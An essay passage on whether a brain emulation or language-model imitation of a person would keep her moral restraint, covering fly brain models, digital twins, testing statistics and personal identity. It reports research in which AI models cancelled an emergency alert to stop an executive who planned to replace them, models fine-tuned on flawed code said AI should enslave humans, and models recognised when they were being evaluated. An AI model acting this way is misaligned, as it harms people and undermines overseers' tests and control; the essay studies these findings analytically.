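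One reason may be that an adult brain can manage without the real bodily reaction. Damasio proposed an "as-if" loop, in which the brain areas that normally represent the body produce the feeling of a sinking stomach without any change in the stomach. An emulation of Mara would include those areas and everything they learned while she had a body. So even on Damasio's theory, the copy would probably still recoil from the pills, though perhaps less strongly than Mara. People's blood vessels tighten when they pretend to hurt someone, but the copy probably wouldn't need working blood vessels to recoil.

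The laboratory could also simulate the missing body. It already has to give the copy a way to see and move, and a heartbeat and gut should be much easier to model than a brain. But the laboratory will be tempted to save money by simulating only the eyes, ears and hands and leaving out organs the copy doesn't need for office work. The simulated body must also keep pace with the brain. If the brain ran at 260 times normal speed and the stomach took one ordinary second to react, the copy would feel its stomach turn more than four minutes after the thought that upset it. By then, it could have changed the prescription and logged out.

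## Digital brain models and language-model imitations of particular people

No laboratory is close to deciding which of Mara's organs to simulate. The most complete brain models today are of worms and flies, and the programs that imitate particular people are language models, which contain no model of anyone's brain. In both cases, something generic fills the gaps in the data about the individual, and what that is matters a good deal for Mara's brother-in-law.

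### Five animals and a shortage of data

Zanichelli and colleagues assess progress in five animals: the roundworm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the worm and the adult fly. They have imaged whole zebrafish brains but are still tracing the neurons. The largest densely traced piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

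Modellers also need recordings of neural activity. By late 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and very few datasets combined recordings and wiring from the same individual. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think a lack of data limits brain models more fundamentally than a lack of computing power. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* mentions a preliminary dataset that combines the activity and wiring of a single larval zebrafish.

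Zanichelli and colleagues say they don't address whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality. Their scale for rating brain models has a column for personality, running from no traits to a complete profile, but they have little to put in it yet. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and the fly within three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the leader of the same project, is similarly hopeful about the human brain but concedes that nobody yet understands how neural firing relates to personality.

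### What the fly models can do

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled about 127,000 neurons of a fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses some of the total, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses it has. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired in every run with the real wiring. It fired in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths.

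The researchers then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It missed four others that also did. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Guessing that no type would lift the proboscis would have been right about 92, or 87%, so the ten correct positive predictions are more impressive than the overall accuracy.

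The model's mistakes are more relevant to Mara. In living flies, a cell type called Usnea strongly affects feeding, but in the model it does not. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the model leaves out, and a genetic experiment supported this explanation. This is a small example of loss by omission, because the model includes all of Usnea's wiring but not its function. Another type, Phantom, may work by silencing a neuron that suppresses feeding. But every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so Phantom has no activity to suppress. A model of Mara with the same simplification could include every inhibitory connection in her brain and still misrepresent what many of them do.

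Several groups have since given such models a body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company says that the model largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes, so hunger doesn't affect this fly as it would a real one. Engineers trained the software that moves its legs to imitate real flies, so its lifelike walking is little evidence about the brain model. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that a rival group made this point by training a simulation of a worm's nervous system to make a fly's body walk. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, discusses a viral video of a fly brain playing a computer game. The system's maker had overtrained it on one track, and it couldn't play any other.

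Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided this problem by connecting brain and body with fixed, untrained rules. Their virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas. When they scrambled which neurons connect to which, it reached only 18%, so the real wiring contributed to its success.

Minnick and colleagues also got the simulated fly to avoid an odour it used to approach, by weakening certain synapses whenever a punishment signal arrived. They had to supply that signal themselves, and their model, like most brain models, leaves out neuromodulation (regulation by serotonin and similar chemicals). With the wiring exactly as scanned, the fly came to avoid the odour even when the punishment came without the odour. It learned properly only after the researchers cut the strength of one class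 of connection to 15%. A copy of Mara with a similar fault might turn against her sister because of a bad afternoon at work.

Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added learning to the model by Shiu and colleagues and likewise had to inject the punishment signal, because the model has no sensors for pain. Asis left out every connection with fewer than five synapses. Restoring these weak connections more than doubled the effect of the training, and a second group of neurons began to contribute to it. Nobody knows how leaving the weakest connections out of a model of Mara's brain would affect her restraint.

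### A copy can be only as good as the measurements

The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* publicises a 2026 review that proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale". On this scale, a brain model's fidelity depends on how finely and completely researchers can measure the particular brain, and on whether they can keep updating the measurements. The number of neurons in the model matters less. In the review, a digital twin is a model of a living person that is updated with new data from their brain. Because the person is alive, researchers cannot slice the whole brain to study it. The review proposes combining detailed microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and an MRI scan of the individual.

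Under this plan, most of the fine wiring in Mara's copy would have to come from statistics about other brains, because an MRI scan can't show synapses. If her restraint lies in that wiring, the copy would get something like an average person's restraint instead of hers. That might satisfy her brother-in-law, since average people hardly ever kill anyone. But an average can also lack something that everyone has, just as averaging a thousand recognizable signatures produces a smudge.

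### Imitating a person with a language model

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley considers copying a person, possibly without a brain scan, by training a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on people in general and then on that individual. He says the technical details don't matter much as long as the copy is accurate, but they matter a lot for Mara because the general training has to supply whatever her own data leave out.

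Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built the best-known imitations of this sort, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then received the transcript of each interview and answered survey questions as that person would. Since people don't always agree with themselves, participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own answers 81% of the time, and the imitations matched them 69% of the time. Relative to people's own consistency, the imitations therefore scored

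0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85.

The imitations did worse in games where people decide how much money to share and whether to cooperate. Their equivalent score, based on correlations, was 0.66. These games are the study's closest measure of moral conduct, though someone who plays them stingily isn't necessarily dangerous.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia et al., 2025) tested language-model imitations of about 2,000 people who had answered over 500 questions. The imitations matched people's answers 72% of the time, compared with 82% for people repeating their own answers. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Toubia et al., 2025) then tested such imitations in 19 more studies. Accuracy was about 75%, but imitations given only demographic facts, such as a person's age and sex, were just as accurate. The correlation between the imitations' answers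 and the real people's answers was only about 0.2.

When most people give similar answers, an imitation's answers can be highly accurate but correlate poorly with theirs. Suppose 2 people in 100 would poison a relative if they could get away with it. An imitation that always answers "I would never do that" is correct for 98 of them but cannot identify the other two. So the laboratory learns almost nothing about Mara if a language-model imitation of her refuses to poison anyone.

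### Whose restraint is it?

The refusal might come from the underlying language model, since companies train these models to avoid causing harm. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models were more altruistic than people in problems that required cooperation, and more inclined to do nothing in moral dilemmas. The paper traced the preference for inaction to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that models played fictional characters less faithfully the less moral the characters were. If Mara were secretly willing to kill, her imitation might well show more moral restraint than she would.

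The imitation might also behave worse than Mara. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs. Canceling that alert is uncomfortably close to changing a number in a pharmacy's records. The scenario was contrived and deliberately extreme, and newer models may behave differently, but it is easy to imagine Mara's imitation doing something that would horrify her, for reasons that have nothing to do with her.

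No large study seems to have compared how imitations and the people they imitate behave when they have a real opportunity to do something seriously wrong. Until one does, it is safest to assume that an imitation's moral restraint comes mostly from the language model, and that Mara's interviews mainly affect how it talks.

### How compactly a network stores good conduct

Language models also provide evidence about whether a mind could store its good conduct in one place. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave a model further training on code with hidden security flaws. The code had nothing to do with ethics. Afterwards, the model gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about a fifth of a selected set of ordinary questions, while the original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the training examples explained that the flawed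 code was for a class on security, so the apparent bad intention seems to have mattered more than the bad code. *Nature* published a version of this work in January 2026.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied models with this problem and found an internal pattern that was most active when a model processed the words of morally dubious characters. The pattern also predicted which models would misbehave. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

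Such a pattern often takes the form of a *direction*. At any moment, the activity in one layer of a language model is a long list of numbers, h. By comparing activity when the model shows a trait with activity when it doesn't, researchers can find another list, v, that points from one to the other. The model's position on the trait is then roughly

s = h · v / |v|,

which measures how far h extends in the direction of v. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found directions for malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. When further training changed one of these traits, the model's activity usually shifted along the matching direction.

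*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports something like EVR's gap between knowing and caring. Changing a model's activity along one direction affected whether it treated a request as harmful, while changing it along another affected whether it refused, mostly without altering that judgement.

A model's character can also drift without new training. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the activity of models playing hundreds of characters and found that it differed mainly by how close each character was to the models' usual helpful assistant. Emotional conversations and conversations about the model's own nature tended to move the model away from the assistant character, and sometimes led to harmful replies. An imitation of Mara that regularly discusses her brother-in-law could plausibly drift in the same way.

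If a brain stored restraint this compactly, someone editing a copy would have an easy target, but random copying errors would barely affect it. In a network where h has 4,096 numbers, a random error typically moves the activity along any one chosen direction by only about

1/√4096 = 1/64

of the error's total size. Systematic errors are more worrying. If a model cleared away serotonin too quickly everywhere, the small errors would all push in the same direction, and that could be the direction that matters.

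There are good reasons to doubt that Mara's brain resembles these networks. A programmer who writes careless code for a month doesn't usually start recommending slavery. A language model learns from the words of millions of people and has to be able to write both saints and murderers, so something like a dial between them is useful to it, whereas Mara has only had to be one person. Her restraint also grew over decades along with everything else she learned, while companies add most of a model's good behavior in a comparatively short final stage of training.

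Chen and colleagues found that pushing a language model away from a bad trait after training could also make it worse at answering general knowledge questions, so even in language models the control isn't perfectly separate from other abilities. These results show that a network can have compact controls for good conduct. They are weak evidence that a brain has them, but much stronger evidence that a language-model imitation of Mara would. A company that trained the imitation for a dull office job could change how it treated everyone.

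### Testing a copy against the original

Whichever kind of copy it makes, the laboratory would want to know whether the copy gives in to temptation more often than Mara does. The obvious test is to put Mara and the copy in tempting situations and compare what they do. Before the scan, Mara would agree to be tested sometime in the following months. Researchers would then arrange for a cashier to give her too much change, a colleague to leave a confidential file open, and a rival to get the blame for one of her mistakes.

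The copy would remember all of this, so it would need new temptations. The researchers could prepare them in closely matched pairs, toss a coin to decide which of each pair Mara faces, and save the other for the copy. They should give Mara both temptations from some pairs, to find out how consistent she is. Otherwise they might blame the copying for differences that also appear in Mara's own behavior from one week to the next.

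They should also include temptations that Mara gives in to. Suppose she returns extra change to small shops but keeps it at the supermarket. A copy that returns it everywhere is less accurate, even though it behaves better, and its good behaviour probably has a source other than Mara. This might be the most revealing part of the test for a language-model imitation, because the model's own training could make it honest but would be unlikely to produce Mara's particular dishonesty.

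Nobody can ethically give Mara a real chance to kill someone, so her conduct with the heart pills has to stand in for a test. Researchers could test the copy with a fake pharmacy login, as long as it believed the login was real. An intelligent copy might realize it was fake. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though less well than people could.

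### What 300 clean results would prove

Suppose the copy gets 300 chances to harm its brother-in-law and takes none of them. If it had a probability p of doing so each time, and the trials were independent, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The laboratory could say with 95% confidence only that the copy's rate is below about 1%. After n clean trials, the upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

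A limit of 1% is not very comforting. A copy that would kill on one occasion in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing the test, since 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. If it then had 1,000 real opportunities, the chance that it would use at least one of them is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The laboratory would know even less about Mara. If she resisted all of 20 temptations, then by the same calculation her rate of giving in could be as high as about 14%. The laboratory therefore couldn't show that the copy was as good as she is, only that it wasn't dramatically worse. These limits also apply only to temptations like the ones in the test, so returning 300 wallets would be weak evidence that the copy would refuse to poison someone.

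### Why running the same copy again is not a new trial

A laboratory could easily run 300 trials on a digital copy by saving its state once and restoring it before each test. But if nothing changes between runs, every run has the same result, and the 300 runs provide no more evidence than one. Adding random noise or redecorating the virtual office helps less than it seems, because every run still starts with the same mood and the same recent memories.

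For example, suppose the copy would change the prescription whenever, and only when, it had just heard its sister crying, which is true at 5% of the moments in its working life. If the laboratory saved the copy on a calm morning, it could run a million tests from that saved state without seeing a violation. If it instead tested the copy at 300 widely separated moments picked at random, the chance of missing the violation would be 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 million.

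Statisticians have a rough correction for trials that resemble one another. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two runs, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With a correlation of only 0.1, 300 runs are worth about 10 trials, and the limit on the copy's rate rises from 1% to about 27%. More runs would hardly help, because even an infinite number would be worth only 1/ρ, which is also 10.

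The fly modellers differ on how to handle this problem. Minnick and colleagues ran the wiring of one animal with 20 different random inputs and starting conditions, called the results 20 flies, and calculated statistical significance across them. Asis treated such runs as noisy repeats of one simulated brain and reported no significance tests. Asis's caution is right for conclusions about flies in general. Mara's laboratory needs to know about only one copy, so it can ignore the shared wiring, but its runs also share the same morning, which matters a great deal.

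The laboratory could instead let the copy keep its memories from one temptation to the next. By the tenth time it was left alone with a pharmacy login, though, the copy would probably have guessed that it was being tested.

### Whether the tests would wrong the copy

Dearnaley argues that uploads would have human desires and would get upset if people treated them as slaves or second-class citizens, so they should have something close to human rights. If he is right about Mara's copy, the test looks cruel, because the laboratory has to make the copy listen to its sister crying to find out what it does afterwards. The copy may still have suffered even if the laboratory then erases the memory.

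Mara could consent before the scan, and the copy would remember consenting. But volunteers can normally leave an experiment when they have had enough. If the copy begs to stop in run 40, it won't remember asking when run 41 begins, so the researchers could ignore its requests 300 times without it ever complaining that they had ignored earlier ones.

A closer copy of Mara could show more about her restraint, but it would also strengthen the case that the test wrongs someone. Testing a language-model imitation is probably less troubling, but the results would mostly be about the language model. The laboratory could reduce the harm by using milder temptations, spreading them over ordinary working days and stopping for good the first time the copy asked it to. It could also cancel the pharmacy login, which would make that poisoning much harder whatever the tests showed.

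## Whether a copy without the restraint would be a copy of that person

Suppose Mara's copy changes the prescription, her brother-in-law dies, and the laboratory tells her sister. Her sister might say "That wasn't Mara" and mean it literally. If moral character is what makes Mara the person she is, anything willing to poison him isn't Mara, however well it remembers the house and the heart pills. No copy of Mara could then lose her restraint, because whatever lost it would no longer be a copy of her.

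"The same person" can mean one and the same individual (*numerical identity*) or someone alike in character (*qualitative identity*). Identical twins may be alike in almost everything, but they are two people. A soldier who comes home bitter and silent is still the same individual who left, although his family may hardly recognise him.

### What people say about someone who loses their conscience

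The best-known evidence for the sister's view comes from five experiments in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014). In one, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant in 2049 who survives a car crash because surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain. Some read that he then thought and acted as before. Others read that he could no longer recognise objects, or that he had lost his memories, all his desires, or his conscience. They rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 for the unchanged patient, 2.7 for the one who couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 for the loss of either memories or desires, and 4.8 for the loss of conscience.

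So people were more inclined to say that the man was still Jim when he no longer wanted anything than when he had lost his conscience. By that standard, a copy without Mara's wish would be more like her than one without her restraint. But 4 was the neutral point on the scale, so even the readers who were told about the lost conscience only leaned towards saying that Jim was gone. The Jim they read about also couldn't tell right from wrong, whereas Mara's copy might still know that poisoning people is wrong.

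The other experiments used different stories and got similar results. When 209 people judged how much a pill that removed a single trait would change someone, they rated moral traits at 61% on average, personality traits at 52%, and desires, memories and perception between 38% and 40%. Another 318 people judged which traits a soul would take into a new body, and moral traits ranked highest whether or not they believed in souls. When 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation, they picked honesty 89% of the time and messiness 6%. Another 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years, and thought that becoming cruel or racist would alter his "true self" far more than forgetting how to do calculus.

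Changes unrelated to morality also mattered in the pill experiment. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, slightly more than losing empathy, at 64%. Losing cherished memories of one's parents scored 53%, and losing memories of commuting 22%. People seem to care most about whatever affects a person's relationships. If so, Mara's attachment to her sister, which causes much of her grudge, may be as much a part of her as her refusal to kill.

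### What relatives say about real patients

Jim is fictional, but Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, put similar questions to 248 people whose relatives had a degenerative disease. The respondents came from online support groups, and about three quarters were describing a spouse or partner. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often changes conduct before memory. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease that mainly affects movement.

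The relatives rated how much the patient was still the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 4.2 for motor neurone disease, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases interfered with daily life about equally. The relatives also reported how much the patient had changed in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and in others, such as curiosity and humour. When Strohminger and Nichols put everything into one statistical model, moral change was by far the best predictor of whether the patient seemed like a different person. With the other factors held constant, one standard deviation more moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived change of identity. The figure for language problems was 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

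This evidence is limited. The same relative supplied both sets of ratings, and a wife worn out by her husband's cruelty may rate him lower on everything. The finding about memory is also weaker among the Alzheimer's patients alone, where the estimated effect was 0.28 but not statistically significant. Even the relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia gave an average rating of 3.0, the middle of the scale, so they were on average undecided about how much of the person was left. Nearly four in five of all the relatives still saw the patient every day, which suggests that they did not regard the patient as a stranger.

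### Getting better and getting worse

In 2015 the philosopher Kevin Tobia gave people one of two versions of the story of Phineas Gage. In one, a kind man becomes cruel after his accident, and in the other a cruel man becomes kind. According to *One—But Not the Same*, people were more inclined to say the man had remained the same person if he had improved. He changes by the same amount in both versions, so people can't have been judging only by how much he changed.

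De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, explain this difference by a widespread belief that everyone is good deep down. If a thief reforms, people say he has found himself, but if a kind man turns cruel, they say he is no longer there. (One result from the pill experiment fits this less well. The pill that people thought would change someone most, at 74%, was one that removed psychopathy.)

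This would be a strange standard for judging copies. If the laboratory also copied Mara's brother-in-law and a fault made his copy gentle, his family might well say that this was the real him at last. If a fault of the same size made Mara's copy cruel, they would say it wasn't her. A belief that people are good underneath can explain these reactions, but both copies would be equally unfaithful to the brains they came from.

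### Similar to Mara, or the same individual?

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many of these experiments fail to separate identity from similarity. Jim without a conscience is very unlike the old Jim, but he still owes Jim's debts and his passport is still valid. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* gives the example of Phineas Gage going to a bank to withdraw money after his injury. No clerk would have refused him because he wasn't the same person.

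De Freitas and colleagues reply that debts and passports follow legal identity, which depends on superficial facts such as a body's date of birth. They think families who say a person has gone seriously mean something deeper. Starmans and Bloom answer in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?* that a person who becomes evil plainly doesn't die. They allow that severe dementia may end a person's existence while the body lives on. But people also say "I'm just not myself today", and nobody takes that literally. Legal identity also depends on more than superficial facts. If surgeons put Fred's brain into the donated body of a dead man called Bob, we would stop calling that body Bob, but nobody suggests renaming a man because he has become cruel.

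Part of the trouble is that the English word "same" can mean either the same individual or the same in kind. Lithuanian has a separate phrase for each, *tas pats* for the first and *toks pats* for the second. When Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika made the difference explicit, Lithuanian speakers were more likely to say that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person. Later experiments that used simple objects to explain the two meanings before asking about people who had changed also suggest that the earlier answers were mostly about similarity.

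Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to answer the criticism by asking what people owe to someone who has changed. They reasoned that if you think your mother is still your mother, you should think you still have duties to her as her child. They asked 290 Americans to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brain of someone close to them with a stranger's. In the scenario, both patients then fell ill, and there was only enough medicine for one. The share of participants who said they would save neither patient was 7% when the operation had changed nobody's mind, 5% when both patients had lost their memories, and 23% when both had lost their consciences.

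This is some evidence that moral change affects more than how similar a person seems. But two thirds of the people in the lost-conscience group still chose to save the patient with their loved one's brain. In a second experiment, 288 people said whether they would care for one of the patients at home. This time a lost conscience made no significant difference to whether people thought the patient was still their loved one, but they felt less duty to care for a patient who had lost either conscience or memories. So people's sense of duty can weaken without any measurable change in who they think the patient is. Similarly, parents sometimes refuse to have a violent son in the house while still believing he is their son.

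Everett and colleagues also doubt that anyone can fully separate identity from similarity. They suggest that the law sets time limits on prosecuting some crimes partly because offenders change so much over the years. That may be one reason, but another is that witnesses forget and evidence gets lost. Many countries set no time limit for murder, however much the murderer has changed.

Starmans and Bloom seem to me to have the stronger argument. The experiments show that moral character matters a great deal to how people see one another, but they are much weaker evidence that people think a person who loses it stops existing. Surveys also measure only what people believe about identity, and those beliefs might be wrong.

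### Whether any upload would be Mara

Jim and Gage each have one body throughout, but uploading can produce two candidates for being the original person. Chalmers imagines that Dave's brain is uploaded without harming him, leaving a biological Dave and a digital one. It is natural to think that the biological one is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions, and that the digital one is a sort of twin. If so, it is hard to see why destroying Dave's brain during the scan would turn the twin into Dave.

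But Chalmers has an equally good argument on the other side. Suppose doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After the first month he is surely still Dave, and he doesn't seem to die in any later month. After 100 months he is entirely artificial. If he survives that, he should presumably survive the same replacement over a few hours, and perhaps all at once. Chalmers leans towards thinking that uploading preserves the person, but says he would hesitate to undergo an upload that destroyed his brain.

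Philosophers disagree about whether an exact copy of a person would be that person. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, and 31% thought the person would die. Their answers depended heavily on their theory of personal identity. Of those who think survival depends on psychological continuity, 67% chose survival and 22% chose death, compared with 12% and 70% of those who think it depends on a living brain or body.

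On the biological view, the sister is right that the copy isn't Mara, but this would be true even if the copy had kept Mara's restraint. The objection therefore works only if copying Mara's mind can preserve her but losing her restraint would end her.

Frankfurt holds that the limits on what a person can bring herself to will define her nature as a person, much as having three sides defines the nature of a triangle. *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love* (1994) discusses Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter so that his army can sail to Troy. Frankfurt thinks that Agamemnon's love for his daughter and his love for his army both help define him, so when he betrays one of them he also betrays himself, and in a sense the man he was no longer exists.

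Agamemnon's story does have a sequel. He fights at Troy for ten years and comes home to his wife, who murders him largely because he killed their daughter. She has no doubt that he is the same man. Frankfurt can reply that he means only that Agamemnon's character has been destroyed, and that may well be true. But that is a claim about what Agamemnon is like, and a copy of Mara with a ruined character could also have a sequel.

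Derek Parfit's theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the objection less support. Parfit counts direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, desire or character trait. Two people at different times are *strongly connected* if they have at least half as many of these connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so an old woman can be continuous with a child whose life she barely remembers. Unlike identity, connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit thinks that connectedness and continuity are what matter in survival, and that an exact replica would preserve them almost as well as staying alive would.

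Suppose that Mara has 10,000 psychological connections from one day to the next and that losing her restraint breaks 500 of them. The copy would keep 95%, which is above Parfit's threshold of 50%. The biological Mara might well lose more than 500 over the next ten years. The usual reason for giving a trait extra weight is that it sets one person apart from others. That reason doesn't apply to Mara's restraint, because nearly everybody refuses to commit murder.

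Parfit describes someone who talks as Mara's sister does. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates, which he means to give to the peasants. He worries that he will grow selfish, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to, and asks her to regard the man who begs as a corrupted later self and not as him.

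The nobleman may be entitled to disown his later self in this way. But he signs the document because he expects a selfish man with his name and memories to turn up in his house and ask for the land back. He doesn't conclude that the estates are safe just because that man won't really be him.

### What the objection achieves

Mara could do the same. Before the scan, she could tell her sister to stop thinking of the copy as Mara if it ever seems willing to hurt anyone. This might spare her sister some grief and could settle practical matters, such as whether the copy may speak for Mara or spend her money. A laboratory that knew the copy had lost Mara's restraint would also be dishonest to sell it to her family as Mara.

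But whether the program counts as a copy of Mara doesn't affect what it can do. The argument's conclusion was that a copy of Mara could have her wish without her restraint. If someone objects to the word "copy", we can say instead that a program made by copying Mara's brain could have the wish without the restraint. The program would remember counting out the pills and still be angry about the house, and the pharmacy's computer would still accept its login.

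The ordinary meaning of "copy" doesn't support the objection either. A photocopy with a page missing is still a copy, though a bad one, and something can be a copy of Mara without being the same person as Mara.

The objection could be dangerous if it reassured the laboratory. "No copy of Mara would kill" can be made true by definition, just as no genuine banknote is a forgery, but a shopkeeper still has to check the notes. The staff would have to find out whether the program had kept Mara's restraint before they could decide whether it counted as a copy of her.

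### Whether Mara would be to blame

Suppose the scan left Mara unharmed, and the copy changed the prescription while she was asleep. Mara didn't change it. Parfit would say that the woman who went in for the scan survives as both Mara and the copy, but even he wouldn't have to say that either of them did what the other did afterwards. Punishing Mara for the change would be like punishing one twin for the other's crime because they grew up together.

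The killing might still be evidence about Mara. If a copying fault had removed the restraint, the killing would show little except that she had the wish, and most people have probably had a similar one. A killing by a flawless emulation after years of isolation would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest that Mara might do the same in those conditions. That still wouldn't justify punishing her, because she has never been in them and may never be. But if her brother-in-law had survived, he could reasonably ask someone other than Mara to count out his pills.

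Mara could still be to blame for letting the copy be used. In many places, the law treats a dog's owner more severely for a bite if the owner knew the dog was likely to bite. Mara knows about her wish, but the laboratory may not. If she agreed to the copying, heard that the copy would work with pharmacy records, and said nothing out of embarrassment, she would deserve some of the blame. If she warned the staff and they gave the copy the login anyway, nearly all of the blame would be theirs. A company that had reduced the copy's concern for other people to make it a better negotiator would have even less of an excuse.

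Mara would probably feel terrible in either case. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander would, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Mara is less connected to the death than the driver is, but the copy acted on a wish she had, and her sister might find it hard to look at her.

If the scan destroyed Mara's brain, only the copy is left to blame. If the copy is Mara, it may have the sort of excuse that people offer for the schoolteacher with the tumour, that something it didn't choose went wrong in its brain. If it isn't Mara, it is a new individual, perhaps a few weeks old, that killed a man over things he did to somebody else. Either way, it may be no more able to care about what it did than it was beforehand, so punishment might do little except frighten it.

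Suppose the laboratory deletes the copy after the murder and restores a backup from that morning. The restored copy hasn't killed anyone and has no memory of the murder, so it would be unfair to punish it. But it has the same grudge and lacks the same restraint, so it will probably do the same thing if the laboratory puts it back in the same job with another patient it hates.
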